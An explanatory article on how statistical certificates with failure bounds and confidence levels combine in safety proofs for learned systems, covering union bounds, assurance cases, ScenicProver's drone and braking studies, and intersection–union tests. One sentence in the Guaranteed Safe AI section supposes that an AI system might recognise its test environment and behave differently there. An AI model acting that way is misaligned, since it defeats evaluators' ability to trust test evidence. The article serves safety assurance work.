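# Combining many statistical certificates in one safety proof: confidence budgets, dependence and reused data

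## What does a statistical certificate say, and what does a proof do with it?

A safety proof is a deductive argument that a system meets a stated requirement, for instance that a drone never comes within 2 metres of the structure it inspects. For conventional software, engineers can often derive the premises from the program text and the equations of motion. They cannot derive from a neural network's weights that it will find a cable against a low sun, so they run the network on many examples and count its mistakes. The premise that the network finds the cable then rests on a sample, and may be false even if the network did well on that sample.

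A statistical certificate is a statement, established from sampled data, that a component fails with probability at most ε. The procedure that issues the certificate errs with probability at most δ. The number ε is the failure bound, δ is the error probability, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The safety proof uses the certificate as a premise.

ε bounds the probability of failure in future operation, while δ bounds the probability of drawing a validation sample that produces a false certificate. Suppose a cable detector has a certificate with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the certificate is true, the detector fails on at most 1 mission in 100 in the long run. If it is false, the developers drew unusually easy examples, a poor detector passed, and its real failure rate might be 2% or 5%. That higher rate then applies to every mission, because the same detector flies on all of them. Over many missions,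 the observed failure rate settles near the real one, but δ does not shrink.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for building safety arguments about vehicles and robots, gives a definition that makes δ precise. Its verification procedure takes a confidence level c and returns a lower bound on the probability that a component behaves correctly. The procedure is sound if this bound is correct with probability at least c. The confidence therefore describes how reliably the procedure gives correct bounds over many hypothetical validation sets. To say that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being good, one would also need a prior probability that detectors of its kind are good.

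### From test results to a bound

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is a zero-failure test, which the component passes only if it never fails in n independent trials. Let p be its true failure probability. It passes with probability (1 − p)^n. If the component is worse than the claim, so that p > ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^n. The developers want a bad component to pass with probability at most δ, so they choose n such that (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

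n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)), which is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

The rough formula slightly overestimates the number of trials needed, so it is always safe to use. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives 300 trials, while the exact formula gives 299.

The required number of trials grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically in 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 299 to 688, while cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 299 to 2,995. The test can also reject good components, and δ doesn't limit how often this happens. A detector that fails once in 1,000 missions is ten times better than the claim of 1 in 100, yet it completes 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time.

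*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation: when N independent samples of a safety measure all come out safe, ε is an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The paper also lists failure rates at which society might accept large-scale deployment, including 1 in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and 1 in a billion flight hours for aircraft. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 30,000 failure-free trials for the robot and 3 billion failure-free hours for the aircraft. A test programme could manage the robot's trials but not the aircraft's hours, so He and colleagues look to methods that concentrate the sampling on rare, dangerous situations.

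When some trials fail, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound takes over. Suppose the component failed k times in n trials. The upper bound on its failure probability is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. At any larger p, a result this good would have had a probability below δ, so the procedure rules those values out. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ, the zero-failure test again. One failure in 299 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.58% at 95% confidence, which misses the target of 1%. A plan that tolerates one failure and still certifies 1% needs 473 trials, and the developers must have settled on the 473 in advance. They may not start with 299, see a failure, and then decide to continue. Vin and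 colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound in their tool and fix the number of tests beforehand for this reason.

Both bounds hold only under two conditions, which the calculation cannot verify. First, the trials must be independent. Consecutive frames of one video show nearly the same scene, so 299 of them amount to far fewer than 299 trials. Second, the trials must come from the operating distribution, meaning that each situation is as frequent in testing as it will be in use. This is hard to achieve in simulation. Vin et al. state that their guarantee is sound for the simulated system and leave its extension to the real system for future work. He et al. split the total error into the sampling error, the gap between the simulated and real machine, and the gap between the simulated and real environment. The error probability δ covers only the sampling error.

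The developers must also fix the claim before they see the data, because a procedure that adjusts the claim to fit the result is wrong more often than the formula allows. Suppose a detector fails once in its planned 299 trials, in fog. The team could restate the claim as "the detector works in clear weather", drop the foggy trials, and report no failures. Fog may really be the cause, but if the failure had been different, the team would have found a different exclusion.

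### Why conformal prediction gives one number

Much recent work on robots uses conformal prediction, a method that attaches an error margin to a learned predictor. For example, suppose a network estimates the position of a cable. The developers run it on N calibration examples, record each error in metres, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a target miss rate α, the margin is the error at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th error. If the next example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it stays within the margin with probability at least 95%.

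That 95% is an average over both the next example and the calibration set. For one particular calibration set, the coverage, meaning the share of future errors that stay within the margin, may be higher or lower. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates the distribution of this coverage to a classical result on tolerance regions. Barring ties, the coverage in this example follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. Its mean is 95%, but it falls below 95% for 44% of calibration sets and below 90% for about 1 set in 40. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the usual guarantee holds for the expected coverage and does not ensure that the coverage is close to the target with high probability. A developer calibrates once and then flies thousands of missions with the resulting margin, so an average over other possible calibration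 sets gives limited assurance about those missions.

A certificate fixes this by adding a second number, δ. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new error stays within the margin with probability at least 1 − ε. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) obtains such a certificate for a driving system by raising the rank, with a correction of √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to the coverage level. The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its mean. This method is simple but needs many calibration examples when ε is small, because the correction must stay below ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 15,000. Using the beta distribution directly takes far fewer. If the margin is the largest of n calibration errors, the coverage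 falls short of 1 − ε with probability (1 − ε)^n, so 299 examples suffice, as in the zero-failure test.

### Certificates as premises

Suppose the drone's detector places a cable within 1 metre of its true position, the planner keeps the path 4 metres from where the detector placed the cable, and the controller holds the drone within 1 metre of the path. Then the drone stays at least 2 metres from the cable. This is a theorem about distances, and a proof checker can confirm it without data. The premise about the planner may follow from its code, but the premises about the detector and the controller need testing, and each comes with a statistical certificate.

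The theorem implies that if the drone comes closer than 2 metres on a mission, at least one of the premises failed on that mission. So if the certificates are all true, the components' failure probabilities limit the mission's failure probability. The deduction adds no error of its own, but it cannot remove the chance that at least one certificate is false, so that chance carries over to the conclusion.

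ScenicProver works this way. The user breaks a system into components and gives each a contract, which states what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a batch of simulated tests, a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof), or an assumption to which the user assigns a probability and a confidence. The tool then derives a bound for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it. Vin and colleagues tried it on a simplified emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers' guarantees for two of them, together with a proof about the filter that takes the median reading, covered 35% of the situations, so the simulation time could go to the other 65%. After 8 hours the tool certified that the car keeps its distance with probability 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when the system was tested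 as a whole, both at 99.8% confidence.

The second case was a simulated drone flying along a wall in wind. The proof covered 53% of the scenes, and 8 hours of simulation gave a failure bound of 0.19% at 99.9% confidence, about half the 0.39% bound obtained without the decomposition. However, part of that improvement comes from assuming that the sensor and actuation contracts held. The study used these assumptions as stand-ins for a manufacturer's specifications or wind-tunnel tests. In a real safety argument, each contract would need its own certificate, with its own ε and δ.

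*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious programme with the same structure. AI systems whose failure would be grave should, it argues, carry a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof covering every case or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

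Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one can conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the zero-failure formula, if every mile counts as an independent trial, the confidence is only 63%, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass with probability 0.37. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 3 million miles. They are more worried about the assumptions. Other drivers may grow more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars, and an AI system might recognise the test environment and behave differently there. In both cases the test data no longer come from the operating distribution, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. They propose stating the assumptions openly in the world model, and calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most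 ε per step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Establishing ε is still a statistical problem, and for a learned world model the obvious source is validation data.

Proving safety in every possible situation is impractical for robots and cars that must work in many complex environments, according to He and colleagues, who argue for proving a bound on the failure rate instead. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues had already reached a similar view in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). They attach an ε and a δ to each elementary statement about perception and want a guarantee of the same form for the whole system, but even for a single monitored network they leave the derivation that combines two such bounds to future work. In *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research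 priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues judge that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurance about how the most capable general-purpose models behave.

The newest of these statements is in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which describes complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts as still out of reach. It says that probabilistic guarantees for components should keep their statistical assumptions when engineers compose them, and it lists the composition of evidence as an open research challenge. All of these statements are researchers' judgements about their own field, not impossibility results. In them, the near-term hope is the kind of argument ScenicProver builds, which uses proofs where possible and certificates for the rest.

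### A drone with 30 certificates

Suppose a drone inspects bridges and power lines, and its safety proof has 30 premises that only testing could establish, such as that the detector finds every cable in range, the position estimate stays within a metre, and the battery model does not overstate the remaining charge. Each premise has its own certificate. The unit throughout is the mission, and a component fails on a mission if it violates its premise at any moment of the flight.

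The operator wants at most 1 failed mission in 1,000 and accepts at most a 1% chance that this guarantee is false. The failure budget, the total failure probability allowed for the system, is therefore 1 in 1,000, and the developers must divide it among the 30 failure bounds. The confidence budget, the total error probability allowed for the whole proof, is 1%. The failure bound for the wall-following drone in ScenicProver, 1.9 in 1,000, is almost twice this failure budget.

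The number of certificates is the first difficulty. If each of the 30 had ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, each alone would match the operator's target. To combine them, the proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. This guarantees only that at most 3% of missions fail, with up to a 30% chance that some certificate is false.

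Dependence between failures complicates these sums. Fog may cause both the cable detector and the landing-site classifier to fail on the same mission, so adding their failure rates counts that mission twice and overstates the risk. Dependence can also lead a proof to understate the risk. Two redundant cameras that each fail once in 1,000 missions would fail together once in a million missions if their failures were independent, but fog affects both, so they probably fail together more often. The certificates may also depend on one another if the developers computed all 30 from the same recorded flights.

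In a project of this size, some component will probably fail its test. The engineers will study the failures, retrain the component and want to test it again, but the held-out data, the recordings kept out of training and design for validation, are expensive to replace. If they reuse the same recordings, they are testing a claim that those recordings helped to shape, and the formula no longer guarantees the δ on the new certificate.

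## How do the errors of the parts add up?

The union bound has a two-line proof. Let N be the number of the events A₁, …, Aₙ that occur. Then

P(at least one event occurs) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N], because N is at least 1 whenever any of them occurs, and

E[N] = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ), because expectations add, even for dependent events.

The inequality is loose only when events coincide. If two components fail on the same mission, N is 2, but only one mission has failed. Take 30 components that each fail on 1 mission in 30,000. The probability that at least one fails is 1 in 1,000 if no two ever fail together, and 1 in 30,000 if they all fail on the same missions. Without information about dependence, the probability could be anywhere between these limits, so a safety proof has to use the upper one.

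### One sum over the data, another over the missions

The drone's safety proof uses the bound twice, with different events each time. Let pᵢ be the true probability that component i violates its premise on a mission.

The union bound applies first to the randomness in the validation data. Certificate i is false if pᵢ > εᵢ, and its procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most δᵢ. The probability that at least one certificate is false is therefore at most Σδᵢ.

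The second use concerns the missions. Suppose all the certificates are true. By the theorem, a mission can fail only if some component violates its premise. This happens with probability at most Σpᵢ, which is at most Σεᵢ.

Together, the two steps guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − Σδᵢ over the data, the whole system fails on a mission with probability at most Σεᵢ. If the developers divide both of the drone's budgets equally, each of the 30 certificates needs ε = 1/30,000 and δ = 1/3,000. Unequal shares are just as valid, and some certificates may not need a share of the confidence budget, depending on how the proof uses them.

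The 30 failure bounds can be added only if they all refer to the same missions. A detector that misses 1 cable in 30,000 in archive photographs may miss a much larger share on the routes the drone will fly. Each bound must also be stated per mission. If the drone takes 500 images on a mission, a failure rate of 1 in 30,000 per image allows, by the union bound, a failure on up to 1 mission in 60.

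Many premises are conditional, but their bounds can still be added. Suppose the controller's premise is that the drone stays within 1 metre of its path if the position estimate is accurate. This premise fails only if the estimate is accurate and the drone strays. This has probability P(strays | accurate) · P(accurate), which is at most P(strays | accurate). The developers can therefore test the controller using only accurate estimates and include the resulting bound in the sum. If the drone strays because the estimate was inaccurate, the estimator's premise has failed, and the sum already includes that failure.

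### What is lost in a single figure

One could also add the two sums. Either some certificate is false, which has probability at most Σδᵢ, or all of them are true, and the mission then fails with probability at most Σεᵢ. So the average risk, over both the draw of the data and the next mission, is at most Σεᵢ + Σδᵢ. For the drone this is 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%. This bound is valid, but it is 11 times the operator's target, and nearly all of it comes from the confidence budget.

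Two development programmes can have the same merged risk of 1.1% but different guarantees. The first allows a failure rate of 0.1%, with a 1% chance that the guarantee is false. The second allows a failure rate of 1%, with a 0.1% chance that the guarantee is false. Over 10,000 missions, the first guarantee allows 10 failures on average, and the second allows 100. An operator who needs at most 1 failure in 1,000 can accept only the first, but can't identify it from the merged risk alone.

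It also misdescribes how failures would occur. A rate of 1.1% suggests a fleet that loses about 110 missions in every 10,000. Under the actual guarantee, the fleet very probably loses 10 or fewer on average, but there is a small chance that it loses many more, year after year, because all its drones rely on the same false certificate. An insurer who covers hundreds of separately certified fleets might reasonably work with the average, but the operator of one fleet has only one draw of the data.

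No one can recover the two budgets from the merged figure. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches ten times its average with probability at most 1/10. An average risk of 1.1% therefore means that the drone's failure rate is 11% or more with probability at most 10%. The inequality gives no useful bound on the probability that the rate exceeds 0.1%. Average coverage in conformal prediction has the same defect. Merging is harmless only for a system that will be used once, such as a drone built for a single flight.

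### The same bound in logic

In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine (1975) define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They state that the uncertainty of any valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This follows from the union bound, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise.

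The Lottery Paradox shows how far uncertainty can build up. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the premise that a particular ticket will lose has an uncertainty of 0.001. The 1,000 premises of this kind together imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Their uncertainties add up to exactly 1, so a conclusion can be as uncertain as the theorem allows, which is the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A conclusion can be much less certain than each of its premises only if it depends on many of them. With two of the lottery premises, its uncertainty would be at most 0.002.

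In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter (2014) study a related effect, in which additional premises widen the range of probabilities a conclusion can have. If two premises each have a probability of 99%, the probability that both are true lies between 98% and 99%. For 30 such premises, the range is 70% to 99%.

The theorem applies directly to premises such as "the detector finds every cable on this mission", whose uncertainty is at most ε if the detector's certificate is true. It does not apply directly to the premise "the detector's certificate is true" with an uncertainty of δ, because δ describes the testing procedure and not this particular certificate. The sum Σδᵢ therefore describes the whole set of tests in advance, and the union bound over the data justifies adding the δᵢ.

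### Sums of doubt in assurance cases

Safety engineers already use such sums in assurance cases, which are structured arguments that lead from evidence through intermediate claims to a top claim such as "the system is safe". In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how an assessor assigns a confidence to each piece of evidence and each assumption. The doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Their rule, taken from a textbook by Adams, is that the doubt in a parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its subclaims. They also offer a less cautious rule that multiplies the confidences.

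Either rule applies only after people have judged the argument to be logically sound. Graydon and Holloway had earlier examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence and found that each could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were meant to assess the logic and the confidence at the same time. In a safety proof, a proof checker can assess the logic separately. Under the sum rule alone, deleting part of an argument raises confidence in the conclusion, because there are fewer doubts to add. But if the drone's developers deleted a certificate to save some of their budget, the checker would reject the proof unless the theorem never needed that premise.

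A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommended either rule for general use. They found that both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and ignore the reasons why a claim has several subclaims. Suppose that testing and static analysis (an automatic inspection of the program text) each support the claim that a program has no unreachable code, with doubts of 5% and 10%. The sum rule gives a doubt of 15%, as if the second method had weakened the case. If the two methods miss problems independently, we should multiply the doubts, which gives 0.5%. When each subclaim covers a different hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby instead average the confidences, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk.

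Bloomfield and Rushby also rework an AI safety case by Barrett and colleagues. Its parent claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. The subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that the developers update the safety case within five days, and that they take the system offline within one more day. Confidence in these subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum rule gives a confidence of 0. Multiplying the three confidences gives 21.8%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exact here because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

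The objection is weaker against the drone's proof, which needs all 30 premises but has only a small doubt about each. With δ = 1/3,000 for each certificate, the union bound puts the chance that at least one is false at no more than 1%. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.995%, so the bound is only slightly too cautious. The gap is much larger when the doubts are close to one half, as in the AI example. The doubts in that example are also matters of judgement, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives this subjectivity as a further reason for caution with absolute values.

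Bloomfield and Rushby draw a distinction similar to the one between the two budgets. A probability can be part of a claim, as in "the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands", or it can express an assessor's confidence that a claim is true. They suggest that a safety argument could use the first kind for uncertainty in the world and the second for uncertainty about the world. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for their approach, explains the difference with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses is uncertain even if the coin is fair, and not knowing whether it is fair adds further uncertainty. The failure bound ε describes uncertainty in the world. The error probability δ deals with uncertainty about the world, but it is the error rate of a procedure, not anyone's degree of belief.

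### ScenicProver's rules

ScenicProver is a tool that implements both sums. Each simulated run produces a trace, a record of the system and its surroundings at every time step. A trace satisfies a contract if the contract's guarantee holds or its assumption fails. Each piece of evidence supplies a lower bound p on the probability that a trace satisfies the contract, and a confidence c in that bound. These correspond to 1 − ε and 1 − δ.

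The Clopper–Pearson formula gives p for a test. For a proof, p is 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. The proof covers every possible trace, so it draws on neither budget. But Vin and colleagues translate only a small part of their modelling language into Lean, mainly arithmetic without loops, which is enough for a filter or an emergency override. A neural network still needs tests. The tool treats the p and c that a user assigns to an assumption as if a sound test had produced them.

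The composition rule combines contracts on two components. If the first holds with probability at least p₁ at confidence c₁, and the second with probability at least p₂ at confidence c₂, then both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁c₂.

Substituting p₁ = 1 − ε₁ and p₂ = 1 − ε₂ turns the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 into 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂), which is the union bound over missions. For 30 components, the bound is the sum of the 30 values of p minus 29. The confidences multiply because Vin and colleagues assume that all the evidence is independent. That assumption would be wrong for two certificates computed from the same flights. Multiplying two confidences of 99.9% gives 99.8001%, while the union bound gives 99.8% without assuming independence.

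The weak merge rule handles a different situation, in which two contracts cover different conditions for the same component. Suppose the first applies when a condition A holds, the second covers all other cases, and each of p₁ and p₂ refers to its own cases. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

p₁ · P(A) + p₂ · (1 − P(A)), again at confidence c₁c₂.

This is a weighted average, like the one Bloomfield and Rushby use for separate hazards. Each run takes place in one set of conditions or the other, so we don't need to add the full failure bounds.

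The general rule requires the exact value of P(A), which developers seldom know. ScenicProver therefore uses a version for the case where the user has proved the first contract. The tool samples scenes from the whole distribution and checks whether A holds in each one. If A holds, the run counts as a success without simulation, because the proof covers it. The tool simulates only the remaining runs, then applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the full sample. This saves time only if the starting scene shows whether A holds, as it does when A concerns weather that stays constant throughout a run.

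### Emergency braking

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each measure the distance, and a filter passes on the median. The median is accurate whenever two of the three readings are, so if the radar and the laser are accurate, the camera's error doesn't matter. Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar is accurate when the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. A Lean proof about the filter shows that, under those conditions, the distance estimate is accurate to within 0.1 metres.

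They also assumed that the speedometer is correct and, with 99.9% confidence, that full braking has at least a 99% probability of slowing the car as expected. They proved in Lean that the control system brakes fully when the measured distance is too short, and that the contracts together imply that the car stays at a safe distance.

The table shows the results for this study and the drone study, each after 8 hours of simulation. It leaves out runs that the tool rejected.

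| | Braking, baseline | Braking, with weak merge | Drone, baseline | Drone, with weak merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Violations | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified success rate | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The braking baseline in Vin and colleagues' paper also combines separate guarantees, although they describe it as a test of the whole system. In the assurance case in their appendix, the simulations certified the perception system at 92.55%, and the tool combined this with the 99% assumed for the brakes to get 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%. With weak merge, perception reached 95.59%, and the same sum gives 94.59%. The comparison therefore measures what the sensor assumptions and the filter proof add to the perception tests. By the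 paper's account they add a great deal, since 15 minutes of simulation with weak merge gave a better bound than 8 hours without it.

The two analyses' counts are inconsistent, however, even though both used the same scenario and the same accuracy requirement for perception. If perception fails on at most 4.41% of runs, as the second analysis certifies, the baseline should have had at most about 158 violations on average. It had 220, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken the contract that the proof assumed, in which case some of the 1,876 runs counted as successes would have failed in simulation. Some other difference between the two analyses could also be responsible. The stated confidence of 99.8% accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

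### The drone in wind

In the second study, a simulated drone flies along a wall and must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor. When it is far from either surface, it must also move closer. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by a camera-based method that loses accuracy in strong wind. A median filter combines the two readings with the previous estimate.

Vin and colleagues assumed that each position sensor is accurate to within 0.3 metres under its rated conditions (good satellite reception for one, wind of at most 6 metres per second for the other). They also assumed a limit on how far the drone's movement departs from its commands in moderate wind. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the Lean proofs for the filter and the controllers in a few minutes, whereas writing the braking proofs by hand had taken significant time. Lean checks both in the same way,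 so the bound does not depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proofs.

No run failed, so the zero-failure formula reproduces both bounds. At 99.9% confidence, 1,752 successes give a failure bound of 0.39%, and 3,718 give 0.19%. The second sample is larger only because 1,980 of its runs needed no simulation. The weighted average also gives 0.19%, because the simulated runs alone give a failure bound of 0.40% and represent 47% of the scenes (0.47 × 0.40% ≈ 0.19%).

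This calculation gives the proven scenes a failure probability of zero, which is correct only if the two sensor contracts and the movement contract never fail. If each contract instead had a certificate with ε = 0.1% and δ = 0.1%, the failure bound for the proven scenes would rise to 0.3%, and the overall bound to 0.53 × 0.3% + 0.47 × 0.40%, or about 0.35%. The δs of the four certificates would add up to 0.4%, lowering the overall confidence to 99.6%. At that confidence, the baseline's 1,752 successful runs give a bound of 0.32%, so the decomposition would give a slightly worse bound than testing the whole drone.

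Each of the three new certificates would also need about 6,900 failure-free trials. A manufacturer could run the sensor's trials once for all its customers, and might certify a much lower failure rate than 0.1%. The result would still apply only to the simulated drone, unless the manufacturer's tests and the simulator both matched the conditions of real flights.

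## Must every certificate get its own share of the confidence budget?

From here on, δ is the whole confidence budget and δᵢ is the error probability of certificate i. The drone's equal shares of 1/3,000 follow the Bonferroni division, which gives each of k certificates δ/k.

The division costs less than one might expect. A zero-failure test needs about ln(1/δᵢ)/εᵢ trials, and with δᵢ = δ/k this becomes

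nᵢ ≈ (ln(1/δ) + ln k) / εᵢ.

Dividing the confidence budget equally among k certificates increases the number of trials each one needs only through the term ln k. For the drone, ln(1/δ) is 4.6 and ln 30 is 3.4, so a certificate with εᵢ = 1/30,000 needs about 240,000 failure-free trials. At δᵢ = 1% it would need about 138,000, so the division adds 74%. With 300 certificates and the same εᵢ, it would add 124%. Dividing the failure budget increases the number of trials much more, by a factor of 30.

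Unequal shares can save money when some trials cost more than others. If one trial of component i costs cᵢ, increasing δᵢ by a small amount x saves about cᵢx/(εᵢδᵢ). The total cost is lowest when this saving is the same for every component, so each share should be proportional to cᵢ/εᵢ. Suppose the developers can test one of the drone's components only in real flights, which cost 29 times as much as a trial of any other component. That component should get half of the confidence budget, 0.5%, and the others about 0.017% each. With equal shares, every component needs 240,000 trials. With these shares, the expensive component needs 159,000 and each of the others 260,000, which reduces the total cost by 13%.

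The developers must set the shares before they see any results, or they could give a larger share to whichever component narrowly missed its target.

### When every test must pass

The developers don't have to divide the confidence budget if they fix all 30 failure bounds in advance, so that they add up to 1 in 1,000, and accept the proof only if every component passes its test.

To see why, suppose the system claim is false, so that the drone fails on more than 1 mission in 1,000. By the union bound over missions, the sum of the true probabilities pᵢ must then be greater than Σεᵢ, so at least one component j has pⱼ > εⱼ. The developers cannot accept the proof unless component j passes its test. Hence

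P(all tests pass) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ δⱼ.

If every test has an error probability of 1%, the developers accept a false system claim with probability at most 1%. So each certificate can use the whole confidence budget, which is 30 times its share under the Bonferroni division.

Component j has to be the same component whatever the validation data turn out to be, and it is, because neither the components nor their bounds depend on those data. Nobody needs to know which component it is. The inequality holds because all 30 tests can pass only if test j passes. This is true however the tests depend on one another, so the inequality would hold even if the developers ran all of them on the same recorded flights.

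Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, because the claim that every component meets its bound is an intersection of 30 claims, and its denial is a union of the 30 ways a component could miss its bound. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed it for buyers who inspect a sample before they accept a product, and published a journal version in 1982. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Some of these measurements are probably correlated, and Berger thought it very difficult to find a realistic model of all nine together, but the test doesn't require such a model.

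The Bonferroni division instead limits the probability that at least one certificate is false. If all 30 components were bad and each test used the full 1%, this probability could be as high as 30%. But the developers would accept the proof only if all 30 bad components passed, which has probability at most 1% under any dependence and is practically impossible if the tests are independent.

Even weaker tests might seem to be enough in that last case. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) describes the test as conservative because two bad components pass two independent tests with probability only δ². Two tests with a 10% error probability each would then give the required 1%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) also mentions a proposal to raise each test's error probability so that good candidates pass more often.

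A second theorem by Berger shows why a safety proof can't do this. In the worst case, one component only just exceeds its bound and all the others are very good. The others almost always pass, so the decision depends on a single test, and the probability of a wrong acceptance can be arbitrarily close to δ. With each test at the 10% level, the developers would accept such a drone about 10% of the time. This case is realistic, since a mature project may well have one hidden defect among many sound parts. Berger adds that, under stricter conditions, no other test in a broad class rejects good products less often.

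### Co-primary endpoints in drug trials

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance for drug companies from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies the same rule. An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, such as pain after two hours. Endpoints are co-primary if the company must show an effect on every one of them. One approach to migraine trials counts a drug as effective only if more patients are free of pain after two hours and more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The company can test both endpoints at the usual significance level, without a correction, because the trial succeeds only if both tests show an effect.

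The FDA requires a correction when success on any one endpoint would be enough. A treatment for burns might either close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and the company may not know which to expect. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 5% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests, and about a 22% chance with ten. The corrections that the FDA describes include the Bonferroni division, with equal shares or with weights that the company sets in advance.

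Co-primary endpoints make it harder for an effective drug to succeed. If the drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. The FDA recommends larger trials to make up for this, and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints. The drone's proof has 30 tests, so the developers will need more trials than the minimum to give good components a reasonable chance of all passing.

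Some people have suggested testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5% to compensate. The FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence about each aspect of the disease. Berger's worst case gives another reason, since only the nausea test would be likely to stop a drug that works very well on pain and not at all on nausea.

The rule is also useful for generic drugs, most of which must be shown to be equivalent to the brand-name version. Equivalence requires both that the generic drug's effect is not much weaker and that it is not much stronger. In *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, Berger and Hsu (1996) use intersection–union tests to simplify the theory of equivalence trials and to derive a more powerful test than the one in the American and European guidelines of the time.

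### When the budget has to be divided again

The argument works only if the developers fix the failure bounds before testing. Suppose they instead calculate an upper bound Uᵢ for each component from its test results and report the sum of the 30 values as the drone's failure bound. The claim now depends on the data, and it may be false because any of the Uᵢ came out too low. The argument no longer applies, because a false claim doesn't require one particular component to pass a test it would usually fail.

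An artificial example shows how large the overall chance of error can get. Suppose each of 30 procedures reports its component's exact failure probability 99% of the time and 0 the other 1%, so each is valid with δᵢ = 1%. The sum of the reported values is too low whenever at least one of them is 0, which happens 26% of the time if the procedures err independently and 30% of the time if they never err together. Clopper–Pearson bounds behave much better, because most of them lie above the true value and the excess in some can offset a shortfall in others. But the δᵢ alone don't guarantee that offset, so a proof that relies only on them has to divide the budget.

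In return, the developers can reassign parts of the failure budget after seeing the results, because with δᵢ = 1/3,000 all 30 upper bounds are correct at once with probability at least 99%. Suppose the detector's upper bound is 1/20,000, which misses its target of 1/30,000, but the battery model's is 1/60,000. The two add up to the same total as two bounds of 1/30,000, so the proof still holds. With fixed bounds and undivided tests, the detector would have failed its test.

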